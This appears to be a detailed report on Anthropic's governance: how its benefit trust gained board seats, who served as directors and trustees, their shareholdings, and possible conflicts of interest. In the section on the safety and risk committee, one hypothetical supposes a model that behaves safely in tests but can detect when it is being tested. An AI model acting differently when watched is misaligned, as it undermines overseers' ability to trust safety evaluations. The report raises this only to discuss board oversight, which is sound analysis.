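Once the phase-in was complete, other stockholders had the right to fill two of the five seats. AI Lab Watch found that the charter gave one seat to the "Electing Preferred Holders" and the other to the holders of voting common stock, but it could not tell who was in either group.

The preferred seat is almost certainly the one Anthropic created in 2023 for investors in its Series C and later rounds. If so, the preferred holders who elect that director would be those investors, or only those with voting shares. Some preferred stock had no vote, so a company could invest heavily in Anthropic without any say over that seat.

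Founders and employees of a private company usually hold common stock. The override provisions in Anthropic's charter refer to voting common stock "held by the Founders", which confirms that the founders had some. It is less certain how much of the class they held and whether they could elect its director on their own. A separate voting agreement among the stockholders defined who counted as a founder. Such agreements often also commit the parties to vote for particular candidates, so the charter alone may not show who chose the common stock's director.

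The board stayed at five seats throughout the phase-in, so the trust could gain seats only if others lost them. Anthropic had intended the newer investors' seat to last, so the two seats that moved to the trust in 2024 probably came from the founders and other holders of common stock, or from earlier investors. If they came from the founders, Anthropic's leaders gave up more control of the board in those months than its newer investors did.

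Each stage gave the trust's directors more voting power on the five-member board. One director can argue and ask questions, but the other four can outvote them. Two directors need one ally to win an ordinary vote, and three can win it by themselves if they agree.

### Removing a director or leaving a seat unfilled

Under the Delaware rule for seats that belong to one class of stock, the trust could remove its own directors without giving a reason, but not those whom investors or common stockholders had elected. In late 2023, it could have removed one director at most. A year later, it could have removed three if it had filled all three of its seats.

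The trust had not filled the seats it had the right to fill, so the rules for unused rights mattered more in practice than the rules for removal. Delaware's default rules treat occupied and empty seats differently. A director normally stays in office until the stockholders elect a successor. If the trust gained the right to fill a seat but did not use it, the current director could remain, even if other stockholders had chosen that director.

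By default, when a seat that belongs to one class of stock is empty, the directors whom that class has already elected can fill it. Under that rule, a single trust appointee could have filled an empty Class T seat without waiting for the trustees, but the founders and investors could not have. Anthropic could have set different rules in its charter or bylaws, but the little available evidence fits the default. In 2024, AI Lab Watch complained that the trust had not elected anyone to replace a director who had left, which assumes that only the trust could fill the seat.

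By March 2025, the charter let the chief executive, if he was also a director, cast a second vote to break a tie. A full board of five could not tie if every director voted. If the trust left one seat empty, however, the other four could split evenly, and Dario Amodei's side would win. The rule did not apply to matters in which the chief executive had a conflict of interest, which would presumably include a vote on his own dismissal.

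### How the rules changed before the listing

The March 2025 charter also allowed for a stricter voting requirement on certain board decisions, which needed the support of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the directors then serving. After September 2023, Anthropic had added some of the charter's wording on board votes.

Three directors out of five is 60%, so on decisions that required 61%, the trust's three directors would have needed the vote of either the investors' director or the one elected by common stockholders. A separate contract, the investors' rights agreement, listed these decisions. Such lists commonly include taking on large debts, and some also include hiring or dismissing the chief executive. If Anthropic's list included dismissing the chief executive, the trust's appointees could not have dismissed Amodei by themselves, even after the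 phase-in was complete.

The board grew from five seats to seven before the listing. The trust would have lost its majority if its entitlement had stayed at three seats. Enlarging a board is an old way to weaken a group that controls part of it. In 2024, AI Lab Watch considered whether Anthropic could disempower the trust by amending the article on board seats, and concluded that another clause probably prevented it.

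Anthropic kept the trust's share of board seats above half. Its prospectus describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", which means at least four on a seven-seat board. Because the prospectus counts seats rather than serving directors, the trust keeps its entitlement when a seat is empty.

The procedure for agreeing such a change had also become stricter. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees and directors could at first agree between themselves on amendments that materially altered the trust's rights. Once the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees also needed the stockholders' consent, unless a supermajority of stockholders acted without the trustees. This requirement was sensible because the trustees could otherwise have chosen most of the directors and then agreed with them to enlarge the trust's powers.

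It is less clear when the board grew. The charter that AI Lab Watch read in June 2024 provided for five seats, so the change came sometime in the more than two years between then and the prospectus. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters explainer, quotes the company's purpose from an amended charter dated 7 May 2026. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft prospectus 25 days later, so it may have used that amendment to prepare for the listing. But the trust's appointees had become a majority in April, and if the board already had seven members by then, Anthropic must have enlarged it before the May amendment.

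## Who has sat on the board, 2021 to 2026

At least eight people have been directors of Anthropic. The company says the trust chose three of them, and the trust probably chose a fourth. The trustees took roughly eight months or more to fill each of their first three seats. Their appointees became a majority in April 2026, but one seems to have left before the company listed in November, which would have reduced them to half of the serving directors.

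### The board before the trust's first appointment

Dario and Daniela Amodei have been on the board throughout the period for which its membership is clear, and probably since they helped found the company in 2021. Only stockholders could elect directors until 2023, so both first owed their seats to stockholders, who included the founders.

Luke Muehlhauser, another early director, worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes include the risks of advanced AI. It is not clear when he joined the board or who elected him. In Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to board of directors*, which also announced Muehlhauser's departure, Daniela Amodei thanked him for helping the company through "our first phase of growth", so he probably joined before the trust could elect anyone.

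Yasmin Razavi's board seat came with an investment by Spark Capital, the venture capital firm where she is a general partner. Spark led Anthropic's Series C round in May 2023. It invested $75 million at a valuation of about $5 billion, according to HotNews.ro's *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran*, a Romanian profile based on reporting by the Financial Times and Forbes. Most venture firms were avoiding Anthropic at the time, and Razavi later told Forbes that Spark had never made a larger investment. She was born in Tehran, studied engineering in Toronto and business at Harvard, then worked as a consultant, an investor and a product manager at Snap before joining Spark in 2017. She almost certainly holds the seat that Anthropic created for investors in its Series C and later rounds.

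By May 2024 these four people were the whole board, although the charter provided for five seats. The trust had held the right to fill one seat since the previous autumn but had not used it.

### Kreps, Hastings and a year with an empty seat

The trust made its first known appointment on 29 May 2024, when it chose Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, which sells software for handling streams of data. Anthropic said it valued his experience of building technology companies and his knowledge of data infrastructure, which would help it serve a growing number of business customers. It announced on the same day that Muehlhauser was stepping down to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, and presented his departure as separate from Kreps's appointment.

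The board therefore still had four members. They now included the trust's first director, but the only director who worked for a funder of AI safety had left.

The fifth seat stayed empty for another year. By March 2025, the charter gave the chief executive a tie-breaking vote, so Dario and Daniela Amodei could win any ordinary vote on which they agreed, even if Kreps and Razavi both opposed them. A fifth director could have given Kreps and Razavi a majority.

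On 28 May 2025 the trust chose Reed Hastings for the board, who had led Netflix as chief executive or co-chief executive for 25 years. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, cited Hastings's leadership, his philanthropy and his "commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025). Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for a programme on AI and humanity. He had also served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, as Advanced Television noted.

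Hastings filled the last empty seat. The same five people were on the board on 12 November 2025, according to *Anthropic* (Pasricha, 2025), an organisation chart that the news site The Information maintains.

### Who elected Chris Liddell

On 13 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Chris Liddell had joined the board (Anthropic, 2026). He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. In the White House he also directed the American Technology Council, which worked to modernise the government's technology. He was the sixth serving director, so Anthropic must have enlarged the board beyond five seats by then.

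Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell. When it announced Kreps, Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, it credited the trust and quoted Shah on each choice. When it announced Liddell, it quoted only Daniela Amodei and Liddell himself, and said in general terms that stockholders and the trust elect the board. Someone who read only that announcement might conclude that stockholders had chosen him.

On 14 April 2026, Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became the seventh director. Anthropic said that with his arrival "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". A majority of seven is four, but the company had publicly credited the trust with only three. R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* noted this discrepancy and that Anthropic had not said which of the other four directors, the two Amodeis, Razavi and Liddell, the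 trust had also appointed.

The fourth trust appointee is most likely Liddell, though this is an inference, because Anthropic did not name the appointee in either of its announcements. Razavi's seat came from Spark's investment. The trust could in principle have elected one of the Amodeis to a seat it controlled. But if it had done so before Hastings joined in May 2025, his arrival would have given its appointees a majority of the five-member board, and Anthropic dated the majority to 2026. The trust would have to have elected an Amodei in the few months before Narasimhan joined, without any announcement. It is simpler to suppose that the trust elected Liddell and that Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced his appointment.

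### How long the majority lasted

*Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), a later edition of The Information's chart, still lists Kreps as a director on 18 May 2026. He had apparently left by the time Anthropic published its prospectus that autumn. Financial Express names six directors in its account of the draft prospectus and omits him. Its separate table of directors' and executives' holdings includes Razavi, who has no shares in her own name, so a lack of stock would not explain his absence.

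Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, described a seven-person board on 21 October. Seven may be the number of seats, with one vacant. The newspaper may instead have left out a seventh director, but a vacancy is more likely because two lists give the same six names. It is unclear when or why Kreps left.

If Kreps left and the trust did not replace him, its appointees were three of the six directors at the listing. The trust would still have had rights over four of the seven seats, but if its three appointees opposed the other three on a motion, the motion would fail for lack of a majority. If the listing charter kept the chief executive's second vote, Dario Amodei's side would win.

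| Date | Change | Board afterwards | Trust-elected directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 to May 2023 | Founding; Muehlhauser joins on an uncertain date | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Muehlhauser | 0 of 3 |
| May 2023 | Razavi joins | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Muehlhauser, Razavi | 0 of 4 |
| 29 May 2024 | Kreps joins; Muehlhauser leaves | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Kreps | 1 of 4 |
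| 28 May 2025 | Hastings joins | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Kreps, Hastings | 2 of 5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Liddell joins | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Kreps, Hastings, Liddell | Probably 3 of 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Kreps, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan | 4 of 7 |
| Between 18 May and the prospectus | Kreps apparently leaves | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan | Probably 3 of 6 |

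The first row is the least certain, since other people may have served in the company's first two years.

### Rights the trust was slow to use

The trust probably gained the right to fill its first seat in September 2023 and used it about eight months later. It could fill a second seat from July 2024 and chose Hastings about ten months later. In late November 2024 it became entitled to a third seat, and with it a majority. It took more than 14 months to fill that seat if it elected Liddell, and more than 16 months, until Narasimhan's appointment, if it did not.

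AI Lab Watch complained in 2024 that the trust had left a board seat unfilled. When trust appointees became a majority of the board, R&D World noted that the company's founding documents had provided for this, but that the trust had not fully exercised its right until then. Anthropic did not explain the timing in its announcements of the four new directors.

Some of the delay may have ordinary causes. The trustees work part-time, stockholders don't pay them in any way that rewards speed, and the people they want as directors tend to run other companies. A search for a director of a fast-growing AI developer could easily take six months. These causes explain the delay in filling the second seat less well, because the board had a vacancy from the day Muehlhauser left and the trustees knew they would gain the right to fill another seat.

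The five-seat board was full once Hastings had joined. Only two of the seats now belonged to other stockholders, but three directors whom the trust had not chosen were still serving: Razavi and the two Amodeis. Razavi presumably held the investors' seat, so one of the Amodeis must have held the third seat that the trust had the right to fill.

The trustees could appoint a third director of their own only by taking a board seat from the chief executive or the president, or by waiting for the company to add seats. Anthropic added seats, and both Amodeis stayed. This may explain why the longest delay came last. If so, the trustees preferred going without their majority to displacing a founder. That was reasonable if they were content with how the company was run, but it left them for over a year without the board majority they were entitled to appoint.

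In April 2026 Shah described the trust's role as "to appoint directors" who would balance the company's commitments to its stockholders and its mission. If that is the trust's job, it failed to do part of it by leaving seats unfilled for months, whatever the reason. Anthropic had intended the trust for extreme events, so trustees who saw none coming might have felt little urgency.

Between November 2024 and April 2026, directors chosen by the trust were never a majority of the board, so they could not have carried or blocked a decision by themselves in an ordinary vote of the full board. During that period, investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026.

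The company did not necessarily obstruct the trustees, who might have offered seats to several people who declined. Earlier appointments also might not have changed any particular decision, since the trustees might have chosen directors who voted with the Amodeis every time. Settling these questions would require records of the search and of the board's votes. Even unused, the trustees' right to appoint a majority can have some effect, because executives who know about it have a reason to keep the trustees satisfied.

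### What the directors own

Unlike the trustees, the directors they elect may own stock in Anthropic, and the three who probably held trust-elected seats at the listing all own some. The figures below are from the prospectus, as Financial Express reports them, and the values use the first day's closing price of $97.17.

| Director | Shares after the offering | Approximate value | Related interests |
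| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | 237,259,602 | $23.1 billion | Votes another 4.6 million shares held by charitable funds |
| Daniela Amodei | 238,030,562 | $23.1 billion | Total includes her husband's options and stock units |
| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 | $17.1 million | Holds most of them through a company, Bodhi LLC |
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 | $0.9 million | A charitable fund he set up may buy up to $300 million of stock |
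| Chris Liddell | 9,410 | $0.9 million | He and his wife may buy up to $3 million of stock through a trust |
| Yasmin Razavi | 0 | None | Spark Capital's funds own a large stake |

The Amodeis' totals include options, which cost money to exercise, so the values given are slightly too high. The totals also assume each of them sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, as planned. The purchases by Hastings's fund and the Liddells were non-binding expressions of interest.

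Narasimhan's holding is the most striking on the trust's side. Bodhi LLC, which he and his wife own, paid $9,999,614 for 16,977 Series H-1 preferred shares, according to Financial Express. Bodhi now holds exactly ten times as many Class A shares, which suggests that each preferred share became ten. If so, Bodhi paid about $58.90 per current share and was up about 65% at the end of the first day of trading. Anthropic raised its Series H round in May 2026, so he probably invested within weeks of joining the board.

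Hastings has less than $300 million at stake personally, because the buyer would be a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends gifts to charity but cannot take the money back. A rise in Anthropic's share price would not make him richer, though it would give him more to give away, and he might still care about that.

Razavi is the only outside investor on the board. She reports no shares because she disclaims ownership of those held by Spark's funds, although she is a managing member of the entities that control several of the funds. HotNews.ro cites a Financial Times calculation that puts Spark's stake at about $11 billion. Partners in venture firms normally receive part of their funds' profits, so her reported holding is a poor measure of what she stands to gain.

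The gap between these holdings matters when the board considers something that would lower the share price, such as a long delay to a model. A 10% fall would cost each of the Amodeis about $2.3 billion on paper. It would cost Narasimhan about $1.7 million and Hastings about $90,000, small sums beside what each has earned elsewhere. The trust has therefore put people on the board who have much less to lose by annoying stockholders than the founders do, though they still have something to lose. But with $23 billion each, the Amodeis may feel free to give some of it up.

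Outside directors' stakes in Anthropic will grow under a pay policy the company adopted in September 2026. It had no formal pay policy for them when Narasimhan joined. The new one gives each outside director $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, restricted stock units worth $325,000 a year, which become shares once the director meets conditions such as a period of service. Narasimhan gets another $30,000 for chairing the compensation committee, which brings his stated annual pay to $455,000, according to Financial Express. More than 70% of that is stock.

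Paying directors in shares is ordinary for a listed company. But in 2023 Anthropic listed share pay as one reason directors tend to favour stockholders, and it has now adopted the practice for the directors who are supposed to correct for that tendency. Paying them only in cash would have been more consistent with its argument, but might have made people of this standing harder to recruit.

### Ties to other businesses

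Novartis is the kind of company Anthropic wants as a customer. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for the life sciences in October 2025 and one for healthcare in January 2026. It also bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up, for $400 million in stock in April, the month Narasimhan joined, and it has set up its own molecular biology laboratory. If Anthropic starts to discover drugs, it could become Novartis's supplier, partner or competitor. Narasimhan would have a conflict of interest in any decision that affected the two companies' dealings, and would normally leave it to the other directors.

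Razavi has invested in Cambridge Aerospace, a British drone maker, and in MatX, which designs AI chips. Computing is Anthropic's largest cost, so a decision to buy chips from MatX would raise the same problem. Liddell is a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an energy company, and he and Narasimhan have ties to the Council on Foreign Relations, a policy institute. Hastings is on the board of Bloomberg, the financial data company.

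Financial Express reported that Anthropic told investors most of its directors were independent, as were all members of its audit and compensation committees. Independence here concerns whether a director is employed by the company or has business relationships with it, so a director can own millions of dollars of its stock and still count as independent.

### Expertise and the safety and risk committee

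Daniela Amodei chaired the board at the listing while also serving as president, and she sat on the nominating committee. Many companies whose chair is also an executive appoint a lead independent director, who can convene the outside directors without the executives and speak for them. Hastings had that role, as KSL reported. Having a lead independent director is especially useful at Anthropic, where the chair would otherwise lead any discussion of whether to keep her brother as chief executive.

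The board's safety and risk committee had two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, who both joined the board in 2026. Neither has a background in AI research, nor does any director the trust is known to have chosen. Kreps, a software founder, came closest.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He was writing about the trustees, but the description also fits the directors they have appointed. Dario Amodei is the director best equipped to question a technical claim about a model's safety, but he also runs the company that would be making the claim. The outside directors must rely on his staff, or on experts they hire themselves, to explain the evidence.

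There is still a good case for experienced executives, because a board usually has to judge safety tests rather than design them. It has to decide whether a test was good enough, whether the people reporting the results had a reason to slant them, and whether to give up a lot of revenue to reduce a risk. Narasimhan has made similar decisions for years. Daniela Amodei credited him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, in an industry where companies spend heavily on a product and then drop it if a trial goes badly. Liddell has managed the finances of very large companies and worked in government, and would know what it costs to hold a product back.

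The comparison with medicine is imperfect. Drug developers follow established standards for trials, and a regulator can refuse to approve a drug. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are much newer, and researchers still disagree about what they measure. Suppose Anthropic's researchers reported that a model had behaved safely in every test but could sometimes detect that it was being tested. An experienced executive would ask who designed the tests and whether anyone outside the company had repeated them, but only a specialist could judge whether the results still meant anything.

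Narasimhan's workload is another concern. He has a full-time job running a company that operates in about 120 countries, and he also chairs the compensation committee and sits on the safety and risk committee. Liddell is the only other member of the safety and risk committee, so he would be alone if Narasimhan missed a meeting.

Adding one technical specialist would do much to fix both problems, and Kreps apparently left a seat that a specialist could fill. The trustees could make the appointment alone unless this is the one Class T seat for which they probably need the founders' agreement.

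## How trustees are chosen, replaced and kept disinterested

The trustees elect Anthropic's directors and also choose new trustees. The company's board picked the first five in 2023, and sitting trustees have picked every successor after consulting the company. Nine people have served, and four appear to have been in office when Anthropic listed its shares: Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. Trustees may not own Anthropic stock, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but one trustee left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive.

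### The first five and their successors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing, according to Anthropic's 2023 account. The board was looking for people of strong character who understood the risks and benefits of AI. It had four members by then, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, so the chief executive and the president helped choose the people who would oversee them. The founders of a charity usually name its first trustees too. The board's choice had lasting effects because the first trustees would elect their successors.

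The 2023 account said only that trustees would elect future trustees. When Fontaine joined in June 2025, Anthropic added that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", and it repeated this in 2026. The company may have had this role from the start, or it may have gained it later.

Anthropic did not explain what the consultation involves. The trustees could just send the company a name a week before announcing it, or the company's leaders could interview candidates and the trustees could drop anyone the leaders disliked. Fontaine said that his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had convinced him that Anthropic took the challenges of AI seriously, so he had spoken with both Amodeis before his appointment became public. A careful candidate would want to meet the people he was going to oversee, so these conversations are not evidence that the company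 has a veto.

A body that elects its own members is hard for investors to capture, but it can keep choosing people who think alike. Shah is the only remaining trustee whom Anthropic's board selected. He was a trustee when every successor was chosen, so the first group's influence has lasted longer than one would guess from the list of current members.

The trust agreement may contain other conditions on selection, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, on 7 October 2026, when the agreement was not public. Four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust's governing provisions as undisclosed.

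### One-year terms and removal

Trustees serve one-year terms, according to the 2023 account. A trustee who wants to stay presumably needs the other trustees' votes each year, so the simplest way to remove one is to let the term end and elect someone else.

The departures of Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson do not quite match this timetable. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic announced that both had "concluded their terms", 28 months after it had introduced them as founding trustees. Annual terms that began in September 2023 would have ended in September 2025. The terms may run from another date, the two may have stayed until the trustees found a successor, or the trust may have changed the length of a term. Both praised the company's leaders in their farewell statements, but criticism is unlikely in a company's own press release, so the statements are weak evidence of why they left.

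Short terms let the trustees replace an inattentive colleague quickly, but give a dissenter little security. If three trustees are serving, two may be able to remove the third within a year by declining to renew the term. If the company's right to be consulted extends to renewals, a trustee who opposes management knows that management will soon be able to comment on their renewal. Governors of the Federal Reserve can serve for up to 14 years, partly to protect them from this kind of pressure.

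Anthropic's announcements don't describe a procedure for removing a trustee before their term ends. Courts can generally remove a trustee for a serious breach of duty, and the company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. Either process would be much slower than waiting for the term to end.

### Nine trustees in three years

The table gives each trustee's main position at the time of appointment. The first five have the date on which Anthropic announced them.

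| Trustee | Position | Joined | Left | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | September 2023 | Reportedly December 2023 | Reportedly to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive and president, Evidence Action | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Serving, as chair | |
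| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | Reportedly April 2024 | Reportedly to join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | 21 January 2026 | 4 August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
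| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | 9 July 2026 | Serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard University | 21 October 2026 | Serving | |

The evidence is weakest for Matheny and Christiano, whose dates and reasons for leaving still need confirmation from a primary source. Christiano reportedly left to help the government test AI companies' models, which would be hard to reconcile with overseeing one of those companies.

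Kahn reports that Stubbs filled one of two open seats and that the other had been empty since Cuéllar left in August. CNA's coverage of the appointment had left some doubt about whether Cuéllar was still a trustee, because it named Bernanke and Fontaine as fellow trustees and did not mention him. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, dates Cuéllar's new job to 4 August.

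In November an Associated Press report still referred to "five trustees", according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The figure probably refers to seats, because Anthropic had announced no new trustee after Stubbs. The same report describes the trustees as voting as a unit. According to loops, a charter amendment in September 2026 combined the trust's 1,000 shares into one. Trustees who disagree about a director must agree among themselves on a choice, because a minority cannot vote part of a share for another candidate.

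### How long the seats stood empty

The trust has had a full five members for only about three months, at the end of 2023. The periods below are calculated from the dates in the previous table and end on the day of the listing.

| Period | Trustees serving | Empty seats | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September to December 2023 | 5 | 0 | About 3 months |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 | 1 | About 4 months |
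| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 | 2 | About 14 months |
| June 2025 to 21 January 2026 | 4 | 1 | About 7 months |
| 21 January to 9 July 2026 | 3 | 2 | 169 days |
| 9 July to 4 August 2026 | 4 | 1 | 26 days |
| 4 August to 21 October 2026 | 3 | 2 | 78 days |
| 21 October to 19 November 2026 | 4 | 1 | 29 days |

The trust had three members for about 22 of its first 38 months. On average, one and a half of its five seats were empty. If each new trustee took the seat that had been vacant longest, Fontaine filled Matheny's seat after about 18 months and Cuéllar filled Christiano's after about 21. The trustees filled vacancies faster in 2026. Bernanke arrived less than six months after Bahl and Robinson left, and Stubbs arrived nine months after they left. Cuéllar's seat had been empty for 107 days at the time of the listing.

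The trust has been able to do its main job, choosing directors, with three trustees. Going by these dates, the trust had three members when each director it has chosen joined the board: Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and, probably, Chris Liddell. Shah credited Bahl and Robinson with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings.

It is less clear how many of the three trustees had to agree to choose Narasimhan. If decisions need a majority of serving trustees, two were enough. If they need a majority of all five seats, all three had to agree. Under the first rule, the current four trustees could also split evenly, for example over whether to remove a director in a crisis. Adding a fifth trustee would prevent even splits.

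The vacancies also left fewer people to do the work. Kreps resigned from the board in May 2026, according to loops, who presumes he had a conflict of interest. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, and for most of that time they were also looking for two new trustees. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported in July that a fifth appointment was still to come, and then Cuéllar left. Three or four people with other jobs were running several searches while the company prepared to go public. That makes the delay easier to excuse, but they would have had more help if they had filled the trust's own seats sooner.

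### What trustees may own and how they earn

Anthropic described the trustees in 2023 as "financially disinterested". When it announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it specified that trustees hold no equity in the company, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Head Topics reports that the prospectus describes the arrangements as designed to minimise trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance.

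Now that Anthropic is listed, minimising trustees' financial exposure to the company is more realistic than eliminating it. Funds that track the stock market will buy its shares, and many people's pensions are invested in those funds. If Anthropic made up 2% of a fund, a trustee with $1 million invested there would indirectly own $20,000 of its stock. That is too little to affect how a sensible person votes, and a rule against it would force trustees to avoid a very common way of saving.

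Anthropic did not say in these announcements how much trustees are paid. The trust's share earns nothing, so the money presumably comes from the company. Cash is better than the stock that Anthropic's outside directors receive because it gives trustees no reason to want a higher share price, but it may give them a reason to want another term. How much that matters depends on the sum and the person. A fee of $50,000 a year would probably mean little to a former chair of the Federal Reserve, while $500,000 could matter to someone on a charity's salary.

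### Employers, governments and customers

The trustees are supposed to be independent of Anthropic's management and investors. Anthropic has announced no rule about what other work they may do, and most of them have had demanding jobs at organisations with their own interests.

Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute that tries to influence American defence and foreign policy. He previously worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and on Capitol Hill, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic has had serious disputes with the same government. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology in 2026 after a standoff over military uses, and the Trump administration temporarily banned the company from selling two of its best models to foreigners, according to *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino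 Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, a Reuters report in Business Standard.

If the trustees had to decide whether to support directors who wanted to hold out against the Pentagon, Fontaine would understand the dispute better than his colleagues, but he would also have to consider his institute's relations with the officials on the other side. When his appointment was announced, Dario Amodei said it would strengthen the trust's ability to guide the company, which explains why Fontaine is useful but not whether he would step aside from such a decision. If Matheny did leave because of RAND's policy work, the trust has not treated policy institutes consistently, though it may have had good reasons to treat RAND and Fontaine's institute differently.

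Stubbs comes from Harvard, an Anthropic customer. He advised the dean of its Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI and helped the faculty's members get access to several leading models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The dean announced on 1 October that Stubbs was stepping down as adviser, and Anthropic announced his appointment to the trust 20 days later. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, where he may have to discuss products that compete with Claude. His successor as adviser, Douglas Finkbeiner, spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic.

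Giving up the advisory post removed the clearest overlap. Harvard is also a tiny customer by Anthropic's standards, and Stubbs gains nothing if it buys more. The committee is a better reason for concern, because his colleagues there may wonder whether he can assess Anthropic's rivals impartially. He could address this by sitting out those discussions. Stubbs declined to comment to The Harvard Crimson and directed all questions to Anthropic. It is odd for a member of an independent body to refer questions to the company he oversees, though a trustee doesn't have to talk to a student newspaper.

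Cuéllar had more outside roles than any other trustee. When he joined, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment, chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation and belonged to the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body. He had also helped lead a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a California law requiring large AI developers to report on their safety standards and incidents. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, so that work gave him no obvious reason to favour or oppose the company.

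### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar's move to the company raises a harder problem. He was a trustee for 195 days, during which the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. He then became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its relations with governments. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard. She also chairs the board whose members he had helped choose.

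The published rules do not forbid this. The ban on owning equity covers people only while they are trustees, and Cuéllar stepped down to take the job. Anthropic said the trust would select a successor "under its normal process". Anthropic did not disclose his pay, but senior technology executives usually receive much of their pay in stock. The ban does less to keep trustees disinterested if they can hope to earn shares soon after leaving the trust.

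There is no evidence that Cuéllar made any decision as a trustee with a job at Anthropic in mind. Social Science Space's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that he started in July as head of a Stanford research centre, a post he had arranged before he joined the trust. That he had just started another job suggests that Anthropic's offer came late. But Bernanke's appointment became public only 26 days before Cuéllar's departure. If Anthropic had already approached Cuéllar by then, he may have voted on who would oversee his future employer.

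Anthropic had an obvious reason to hire him. It was in conflict with the White House, and few people have his experience of government, courts and AI policy. Trustees chosen for their stature will often be people the company would like to hire, so the problem could recur. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and working for Anthropic would reduce the temptation. Some candidates might refuse to serve on those terms, but they would probably be the ones who most needed the rule.

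### Donors, founders and charities

Several of the first trustees came from a small network. Robinson led organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took the risks of advanced AI seriously early on. Bahl and Shah ran global health and poverty charities, causes the movement also favours. Luke Muehlhauser, who was on the board that selected them, worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds such charities and AI safety. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

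Trustees with these connections could comply with the ban on equity and still have reasons to avoid conflict with Anthropic's founders or early backers. A charity's chief executive, for example, might worry about the next grant. Anthropic's 2023 account did not discuss grants to trustees' employers. Much of this concern has passed, because Shah is the only one of the five who is still a trustee.

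A similar conflict could arise on a much larger scale. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which will give money to philanthropic organisations and may support people harmed by AI. At the first day's closing price, 5% of the company was worth about $64 billion. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which for Dario and Daniela Amodei would be about $18.5 billion each.

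Global health is an obvious use for such money, and Shah runs a global health charity. If the charity became a candidate for grants, he would have a professional interest in Anthropic's share price even without owning shares, since a 10% rise would add more than $6 billion to the fund. He would also have a reason to stay on good terms with the founders. Neither the fund nor the founders are known to have given his charity anything. Kahn describes the fund as separate from the trust, which should stop trustees from directing money to themselves. Trustees could still hope for grants, so a rule against grants to trustees' employers would be a simple precaution.

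### Advising the company they oversee

Trustees elect directors and advise Anthropic's leaders, and Bernanke will also help with the company's research on how AI affects the economy. Daniela Amodei said that his judgement would make Anthropic better at anticipating those effects. He probably can improve the research, but he could also end up judging how the company uses work he contributed to. For example, if the research found that AI was eliminating jobs much faster than Anthropic had publicly admitted, the trustees might have to decide whether the directors were responding properly.

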